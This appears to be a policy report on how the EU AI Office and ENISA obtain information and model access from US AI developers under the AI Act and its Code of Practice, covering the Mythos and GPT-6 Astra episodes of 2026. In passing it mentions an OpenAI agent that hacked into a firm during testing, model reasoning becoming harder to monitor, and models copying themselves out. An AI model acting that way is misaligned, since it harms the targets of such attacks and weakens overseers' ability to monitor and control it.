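# How the EU works with US AI developers on AI security

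## The EU bodies, the American developers and the law between them

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through the AI Act, a 2024 law formally called Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Act calls the companies that make these models "providers", and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them through its AI Office. A provider comes under the law once it places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

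Most providers of highly capable models are American. In mid-2025, Dataconomy named some well-known models in the Act's strictest category, all of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for providers. Of these five, only Mistral, which is French, is European.

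These companies also hold much of the evidence about the risks. Outsiders can learn something by using a released model, but usually only the developer knows how much computing went into training, what its own testers found before release, and how well it protects the model from theft. The Commission could in principle do more of its own testing, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reports that the Commission has limited resources and competes with private companies for AI specialists. It therefore needs either the developers' cooperation or the power to compel it.

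### Two meanings of AI security

"AI security" covers two problems, and EU officials have to deal with both. The first is protecting the model itself. Its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are files that a thief can copy, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The second is preventing the model from harming others. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a criminal break into a bank or a power grid. It may also attack without being asked, and Bertuzzi mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked into an AI firm during testing in 2026. The two problems overlap when someone steals a model with strong hacking skills.

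The Act specifically requires providers of the most capable models to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. It has no separate article on hacking by models, which instead falls under a broader duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence as one of these risks, along with chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Some people think hacking already gets too much attention. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend its enforcement resources only on cyber offence and loss of control.

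### Which models the law singles out

The Act loosely defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently, and can be built into other products. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites a rule of thumb from the Act's preamble that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count.

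Providers of a smaller group of models, called general-purpose models with systemic risk, have extra duties. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model that qualifies one year may look ordinary a few years later. To make it workable, lawmakers set a computing threshold in Article 51. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications), it counts as having such capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise. In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and said that "a handful of companies" made models with systemic risk.

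The threshold is only a first test for systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as test results and the number of users. It can change the threshold as training methods improve. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

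Outsiders cannot count training operations directly, so the Commission relies on the provider to notify it. Under Article 52, the provider must do so within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so a notification can fall due before training has finished. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider did not report, it can designate the model without a notification.

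### What providers must do

The basic duties are in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model enough for them to understand what it can and cannot do;
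- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training;
- cooperate as necessary with the Commission and national authorities.

Providers that release a model openly, with its weights, are exempt from the first two duties, but only if the model has no systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
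- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and the infrastructure it runs on adequately secure.

Not much of this reaches Brussels automatically. Providers must send their notifications and incident reports unprompted, but the technical documentation, which has the detail a security official would want, stays with the company until the AI Office requests it. What Brussels learns therefore depends largely on whether officials ask and what companies volunteer. The Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Providers may rely on it to show that they meet their duties, and Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western developers have signed, with the notable exception of Meta. A company that does not sign has the same duties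 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

Article 54 of the AI Act, included in the full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires providers from outside the EU, such as American companies, to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers to the AI Office. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Office why. This gives the Commission a contact within its jurisdiction, although the people who know the model may be in California.

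The companies get some protection in return. Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These limits matter a good deal to a developer worried about theft, because every copy of a sensitive document held in Brussels could be stolen.

### The bodies on the EU side

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust them to the AI Office. The Office is not a separate legal entity, and the text in Osborne Clarke makes clear that the Act's references to it mean the Commission. Its staff work in DG CONNECT, the Commission's technology department, and CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* gives the compliance unit's code as CONNECT.A.2.

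The Commission, which would decide any fine on OpenAI or Google, also negotiates trade with Washington. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned Bertuzzi that the US administration could see enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests". By August 2028 the Commission must review whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and a report due a year later must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency.

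The other bodies advise, alert or scrutinise. None of them can order a developer to do anything under the rules on general-purpose models.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission on enforcement, and the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model. The Office attends its meetings but has no vote.

The Scientific Panel has more influence over individual cases. It has 60 experts, according to the European Commission, and had held its first meeting by early August 2026. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which the Commission may use as grounds for an investigation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf, and the Commission can appoint panel members to test a model. Members must publish a declaration of interests and be independent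 of every AI provider. The independence requirement is sensible, but it presumably excludes many of the people who know frontier models best.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a surprisingly small role in the Act given how much current worry is about hacking. It has a permanent seat on an advisory forum, alongside the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and three standards organisations. The forum must meet at least twice a year and can write opinions. The seat doesn't entitle ENISA to access models, so it has to get access by agreement with the developer or through the Commission.

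The European Parliament passes AI law jointly with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Parliament can also veto some of the Commission's later adjustments, including a change to the 10^25 threshold, by objecting within three months. Its members can question the Commission and invite companies to answer questions, but the Act gives them no power to demand documents from a developer.

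National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a provider when they need help with their own work. But Article 2 leaves national security to the member states, so a national security agency may be able to make its own arrangement with an American developer outside the Act.

### Duties first, powers a year later

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, order evaluations, require changes and impose fines began on 2 August 2026.

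In the year between, the duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not enforce them. OpenAI, for example, was already legally required to keep its documentation, report serious incidents and cooperate. If it refused an official's request for a document, it would arguably have broken the law, but the Commission could not formally demand the document or fine the company. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

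The AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how the companies assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The document names no company and no practice that changed as a result, so it's hard to tell how much the dialogues achieved.

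Accounts differ somewhat on how much changed in August 2026. Christoph had argued in May that the Office's choices in its first months would show providers whether to treat the Code of Practice as a serious framework or "a voluntary gesture". The European Commission stressed continuity. It called the dialogues its "first tool of choice", expected if anything to intensify them, and reserved the new powers for cases where talking is not enough. These positions are compatible up to a point, because a company may well talk more freely to a regulator that can fine it. But the threat of a fine has to be believable, and it will eventually stop being believable if officials never use the power.

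The starting date stayed the same when amendments postponed other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. They delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Both problems matter less for general-purpose models, because the Commission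 enforces those rules itself and the Code of Practice already exists.

The amendments extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying model, and to AI systems inside very large online platforms. Christoph warned that the extra work would worsen the Office's shortage of resources.

### The channels, from informal talks to fines

Since August 2026, EU officials have had several ways to get an American developer to provide information or take action, listed here roughly from gentlest to most forceful. Officials can skip steps. For example, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first sending a formal information request.

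1. Informal talks: AI Office staff discuss compliance with a provider, with no formal deadline or penalty attached.
2. Routine reporting: companies that signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office the documents they promised.
3. Negotiated access: a developer agrees to let a European body use a model that it keeps from the general public.
4. Incident reports: a provider must tell the AI Office about serious incidents without waiting for a question.
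5. Structured dialogue: the AI Office opens a discussion with a provider before the Commission uses a formal power.
6. Information request (Article 91): the Commission demands documents or answers by a set date.
7. Commission evaluation (Article 92): the provider must open its model to testing, which can extend to source code.
8. Required measures (Article 93): the Commission tells a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model.
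9. Fines (Article 101): up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

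## Routine reporting under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into a list of documents with deadlines. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and other interested groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains nearly all of the Code's material on AI security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) organises that chapter into ten commitments, which apply throughout a model's life.

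In the same month the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on how it interprets the Act. They aren't binding, but they guide its enforcement. Together with the Code, they produce this schedule:

| Document | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Notification under Article 52 | Within two weeks of the company knowing that the model meets or will meet the computing threshold |
| Safety and security framework | Within five business days of the company approving it. Approval must come within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release |
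| Model report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of the company approving it, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |

The Act directly requires only the notification, and the other deadlines come from the Code. Companies send everything through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

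### The notification

A company can submit a short notification that gives its estimate of the training computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explains how it reached the number. The European Commission expects companies to make the estimate before the main training run starts. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting computation, because later work on the same model adds to the total.

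The guidelines make it hard for a company to argue that its model should be exempt from the stricter rules. The company has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't base its argument on safeguards, such as the model's refusal to help hackers.

The notification is probably most useful to security officials as an early warning. They can infer little about how well a model can hack from the number of operations used to train it, but the AI Office learns that a large model is coming, perhaps months before release, and can start talking to the developer.

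### The framework

The framework sets out the company's standing rules for systemic risk across all its models. It centers on risk tiers, which are levels of capability that call for stronger protection. For hacking, a company might set one tier for models that help a novice write working malware and a higher one for models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The company must describe the protections each tier would require.

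The developer must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, and can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This could be quite useful to European cyber defenders, who would otherwise learn of a jump in hacking ability only when the model appears. The framework must also state who in the company is responsible for each part of risk management, and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over release decisions.

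At least once every 12 months after release, the company has to check whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed its own rules. The AI Office is entitled to the framework and any updates, without redactions. Samwald and colleagues do not list the yearly check among the documents companies must send, so officials may have to ask whether a company has broken its own rules.

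Some companies and researchers have written frameworks to satisfy European and American law at once. In May 2026, OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" that covers both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already drawn on both in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). This overlap makes the Code less work to follow, since an American developer would have to write much of the material anyway.

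### The model report

A model report normally covers one model. The company must justify in the report its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and list the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside testers influenced the decision.

The report must also contain all test results that matter for systemic risk, an account of how the testers scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples are important because a specialist who reads them can often tell why a model failed. A model can fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, because it refused to try, or because the test software crashed, and the score is the same in each case. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

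In the report, the company outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It also reports developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

The Code does not require approval, so a company can deliver the report on the day of release and start selling the model without waiting for a reply. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the company's justification for release and the wider developments, but it can omit the test results. The AI Office may then see those results three weeks after customers start using the model. For a model that is good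 at finding software flaws, this delay is probably the weakest point in the schedule, because attackers could do a lot of damage in three weeks.

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the model's original justification, it must finish a new risk assessment and update its report before releasing the change. After other developments, such as a serious incident, it only has to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time".

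### What the AI Office sees and the public does not

Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive information and details that would help someone defeat their safeguards. The summary of a model report must still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms.

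The AI Office gets the complete version, but the public summary may omit the random test samples, the six-month development plan and the description of defences against theft. On request, the Office can also see a detailed description of the model's architecture and the company's records of its key risk decisions.

A developer may redact a model report if national security laws that apply to it require this. For OpenAI or Anthropic, those would include US laws, so the US government could in principle keep part of a report from the EU. The results most likely to be redacted are presumably those on cyberattacks and weapons, which European security officials would most want to read.

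### Outside testers

With two exceptions, the Code requires companies to have independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, test a model as part of the full risk assessment before release.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. It must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship model with better hacking skills should not.

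The other exception applies when the company looked early for qualified testers but failed to appoint any. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks, and explain itself in the model report. In 2025 this excuse was fairly believable. The European Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that outside testing was still a young field with inconsistent methods, and promised to take this into account in enforcement. The exception should become harder to use as the field grows.

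Testers must have adequate time, information and computing power. The Code's benchmark for time is 20 business days for most kinds of test. Where appropriate, testers also get the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Without that version, they may learn that the model refuses dangerous requests but not what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

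After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again including a version with minimal safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt here too.

These provisions are strong for a voluntary code, but they let the company choose the testers and do not entitle the AI Office or ENISA to be included. The Office gets the testers' reports where confidentiality agreements allow.

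### Protecting the weights from theft

Each company must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and "other expected threat actors". The requirement doesn't name foreign intelligence services, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack, as a frontier developer surely should. The lack of a common minimum level of protection against governments is a notable gap in the Code, because governments are the attackers with the most resources.

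The Code then lists protections. Companies should, for example:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security;
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access;
- run background checks on staff who could get at unreleased weights;
- isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out.

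A company can replace most of these protections with other methods that achieve the same purpose if it explains the change in the model report. It can also phase protections in as a model becomes more capable. The security commitment does not cover a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

In routine reporting, the AI Office reads companies' descriptions of their security protections but doesn't inspect the protections themselves. Reports from outside security reviewers would help, but the Code calls for such reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. A company confident in its own security team could therefore give the Office only its own account.

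### What signing buys

The European Commission promises to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and says they will benefit from "increased trust". If a signatory breaks the Act, the Commission may count the company's work under the Code in its favour when setting a fine. The Commission also said in its *General FAQ* that it would not treat a new signatory as having broken its commitments just because some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, took time to put in place.

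A company that does not sign the Code has to report its own measures to the AI Office, and the Commission suggests comparing them with the Code point by point. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about it.

However, the Code's opening pages state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a signatory can still be investigated. Only formal European technical standards, once they exist, would create a legal presumption that a company complies. A signatory can also withdraw from the Code at any time.

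The benefit of signing therefore depends mostly on how the Commission uses its discretion. Christoph argues that the Commission has to treat signatories visibly differently from other companies if it wants to give more companies a reason to sign. That seems right, because if signatories sent detailed reports while other companies heard nothing from the Commission, signing would just look like extra work.

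### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies for which the safety and security chapter may have little practical effect. OpenAI's July 2025 announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, made its signing conditional on the AI Board approving the text, which the Board did.

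xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules overreach. It has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. For AI security this matters little, because xAI accepted the relevant chapter.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The claim that it goes beyond the Act has some basis, since the Act requires adequate cybersecurity in a few words and the Code spends several pages on it. But by not signing, Meta also gave up the clearest available account of what the Commission considers adequate.

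There is little sign that the big American companies joined or left the code in 2026. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories when the AI Office set up a group for them, more than the September list shows. It is unclear whether some companies left or the signatories were counted differently. All the large American signatories named in the newsletter were still on the list in September, and Meta was still not on it.

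### Meetings between the documents

The European Commission encourages companies to talk informally with the AI Office while they are still training a model. These conversations are mostly confidential. A little more is known about the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs so that companies apply the Code consistently. Membership is optional, but most signatories joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

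CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting on 17 July 2026, two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The AI Office explained how companies could study the way people use a model after release and use what they learn in their risk assessments. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to go further than it otherwise would if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model, on the reasoning that its own model then adds little danger. The AI Office told companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

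This is one of the few public examples of the Office pressing companies on the substance of their frameworks. CADE names no company that changed its clause afterwards, so the effect is unknown. The Office's evident worry is that if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could loosen the limits at all of them.

The Office is also publishing more detailed advice. In October 2026 the Commission released its legal study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which covers the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk and includes a checklist for companies. Such advice could gradually reduce the room for interpretation without anyone renegotiating the Code.

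### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Marginal-risk clauses are possible because companies set their own limits. The Code requires a safety margin and measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. But the company decides where each tier begins and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two developers could put models with equal hacking capabilities in different tiers and both comply with the Code.

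Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that companies present judgement calls as technical facts. Two of her examples come from the system card (public safety report) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI assumed the model could have done it and counted the refusal as a success. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. Her third example is Anthropic, which withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release and a few days later committed to hosting outside evaluators.

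She accepts that all these decisions may be defensible. Counting refusals as successes is the cautious choice, since it makes the model look more dangerous. But she objects that companies don't have to identify such decisions as judgment calls, which makes them hard for outsiders to challenge.

Her remedy is for the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make such judgements. Companies would record what they decided at each point and why. The Office would not tell them what to decide, but it could compare companies and ask an outlier to explain its decisions. She wants this included in the next revision of the Code, which the AI Office has to review at least every two years.

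The criticism is somewhat overstated as a description of the existing rules. Her examples come from public sources, and the AI Office should know more than the public does. A model report has to explain how testers scored each relevant evaluation and how the company decided to proceed, so it should cover the treatment of refusals and the decision to release Astra. The Code also requires testers to use up-to-date methods and try at least as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as the likely attackers would.

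Her point about comparison is better supported. Each company organises its justification around its own tiers, so an official with reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can't compare them directly.

There is a good case for leaving the methods open. Samwald and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how best to make these models safe, and want to reward companies that find better or more efficient ways to do so. A fixed hacking test could be out of date within months, and developers might train their models to pass it. Martino Lena largely agrees, and considers fixed safety standards too optimistic given how fast the technology is changing.

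Her proposal is compatible with that flexibility because it standardises what companies explain and leaves them free to choose how they test. It looks worth trying, and it would cost little compared with building a testing laboratory. If it fails, the most likely reason is that companies fill in the list with vague, lawyerly text and officials lack the expertise to challenge it. The proposal also wouldn't settle how much hacking ability is too much. The Commission would have to do that by stating its own limit or rejecting a company's limit in a real case. If the list became part of a revised Code, it would apply only to companies that signed the new version.

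## How ENISA got access to restricted cyber models in 2026

In routine reporting, companies give the AI Office their own account of a model. Officials need access to the model itself to check that account or to use the model to protect European networks. They can usually buy access like anyone else, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted some of their strongest hacking models to organisations they had vetted, so the EU had to ask for access. By 10 September, ENISA was testing a model from each company. OpenAI had volunteered access, while the talks with Anthropic had taken all summer.

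### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own defences. It set up Project Glasswing, which let Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others use Mythos to look for flaws in their own products. About 50 organisations had access at first. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* explains that members could use the model only for defence.

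Most of the early members were American. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could also try Mythos, but no EU institution could.

EU officials met Anthropic on 15 April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, and had held four or five meetings by 11 May. Accounts differ on whether they asked for access to the Mythos model. Landauro reported for Reuters that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the two sides had not yet discussed access. A day later, Schaefer (2026) wrote in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the Commission had been trying to get Mythos for weeks. When a journalist asked Regnier whether the Commission had requested access, he avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

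Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), published on 28 May, is the first report of a definite EU plan to ask for access. Some of the delay that spring may therefore have come from the EU side.

### Parliament's pressure in May

In May, 30 Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

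The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May. The company declined, citing short notice. Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak called its decision "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

The committee went ahead without Anthropic. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that members asked whether Europe could defend itself at all and warned of large attacks on hospitals and banks. Leila Chaibi, a French member of The Left group, was worried about open models that developers, including Chinese ones, could produce within six to twelve months. If she was right, access to Mythos would give European defenders some time but not solve their problem.

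The officials at the hearing were calmer. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, said its analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos. Nobody at the office had been able to use the model, so the analysis presumably relied on Anthropic's documents and other people's tests. Hans de Vries, speaking for ENISA, said companies were already fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. He expected a few painful years but no "doomsday", according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

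The pressure continued through May. In a plenary debate, the Czech Green MEP Markéta Gregorová said Europe should use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Other demands had little to do with Anthropic. Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal group, called in *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (2026) for member states to implement existing cybersecurity law faster and for the EU to build its own language model.

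It is unclear how much this pressure influenced Anthropic. The company invited ENISA about three weeks after the hearing, which suggests the pressure may have worked. But it was also about to admit some 150 other organisations to Project Glasswing, so ENISA may have been part of a planned expansion. The Next Web points out that the Commission has never said whether the pressure made a difference.

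### OpenAI's EU Cyber Action Plan

While Anthropic was still holding back, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Four days later it publicised its EU Cyber Action Plan. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who heads the company's "OpenAI for Countries" programme, wrote to the Commission and the member states to explain the plan.

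OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.5-Cyber to recipients including businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office (Quartz, 2026). Newman and Figueiredo (2026), in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, reported that the AI Office would also get the ordinary GPT-5.5. The plan included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and Telefónica were already using GPT-5.5, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*.

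The Commission welcomed the offer and said a similar result with Anthropic would be ideal. It had not decided which of its people should get the model. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and its parent department, DG CONNECT, as possibilities.

Schaefer described OpenAI as already sharing the model, but on 11 May the Commission was still talking about an offer. The date ENISA first used an OpenAI cyber model is not public, and access could have taken weeks or months to arrange. In September, Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later model than the one offered in May. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), from 31 July, describes work with "EU and national cyber agencies" since May but gives no date for ENISA's access.

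### From San Francisco to September

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cites sources who said the company told the Commission over the following weekend that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was expanding the project to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not name ENISA, and said each organisation had to meet its security requirements first.

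Some journalists reported that ENISA already had access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had "received access". At about the same time, an ENISA official told the press that the agency had no active access. In July, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) still reported that ENISA had gained restricted access through Glasswing. The most likely explanation is that reporters mistook the invitation for access. ENISA might also have tried the preview version over the summer without announcing it, but this is unconfirmed.

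In June a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest model, Mythos 5, worldwide. The US government lifted the order on 30 June, and the talks with ENISA continued.

Anthropic appeared before the internal market committee on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Greenberg described the company's conversations with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA as constructive. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Van Sparrentak told Politico that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

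On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The spokesman also said that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

ENISA got access to Astra within about a week of its release by OpenAI on 3 September. The Next Web contrasts this with Mythos, which ENISA got five months after its announcement and more than three months after Anthropic's agreement in principle.

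The contrast is real but a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had just released Astra, whereas Anthropic had never made Mythos 5 generally available. A restricted model such as GPT-5.5-Cyber would be a closer comparison, but nobody has published the date when ENISA got access to such a model from OpenAI. The agency was probably able to start on Astra quickly because it had already agreed terms with OpenAI for an earlier model.

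### Which versions ENISA could test

News reports often say just "Mythos", but Anthropic had made three versions by September 2026, and ENISA's position was different for each.

| Model | Release | ENISA's access by 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, to Project Glasswing members | Invited in late May, no confirmed use |
| Mythos 5 | June, to approved partners | Testing it |
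| Mythos 5.1 | Restricted | None |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May, limited preview | Offered to EU bodies in May, no confirmed use |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Date not reported | Received it before Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Testing it |

According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, Glasswing members were using Mythos Preview when Anthropic made its offer, and the company did not intend to release that model generally. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) describes the offer as a promise of Mythos 5. More likely, the talks began with Mythos Preview and ended with its successor, Mythos 5.

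Anthropic also sold the model underlying Mythos 5 to the public, with more restrictions, as Fable 5. Fable 5 became widely available again after the US order ended. ENISA could presumably have tested it as an ordinary customer, but the extra restrictions would have hidden much of what the agency wanted to see.

Anthropic did not give ENISA access to Mythos 5.1, which it had also withheld from the British institute, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

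Even for Mythos 5, neither side has said which configuration ENISA received. The same model can score very differently on a hacking test depending on its safeguards, so outsiders would need to know the configuration to interpret any result.

### What the two sides had to settle

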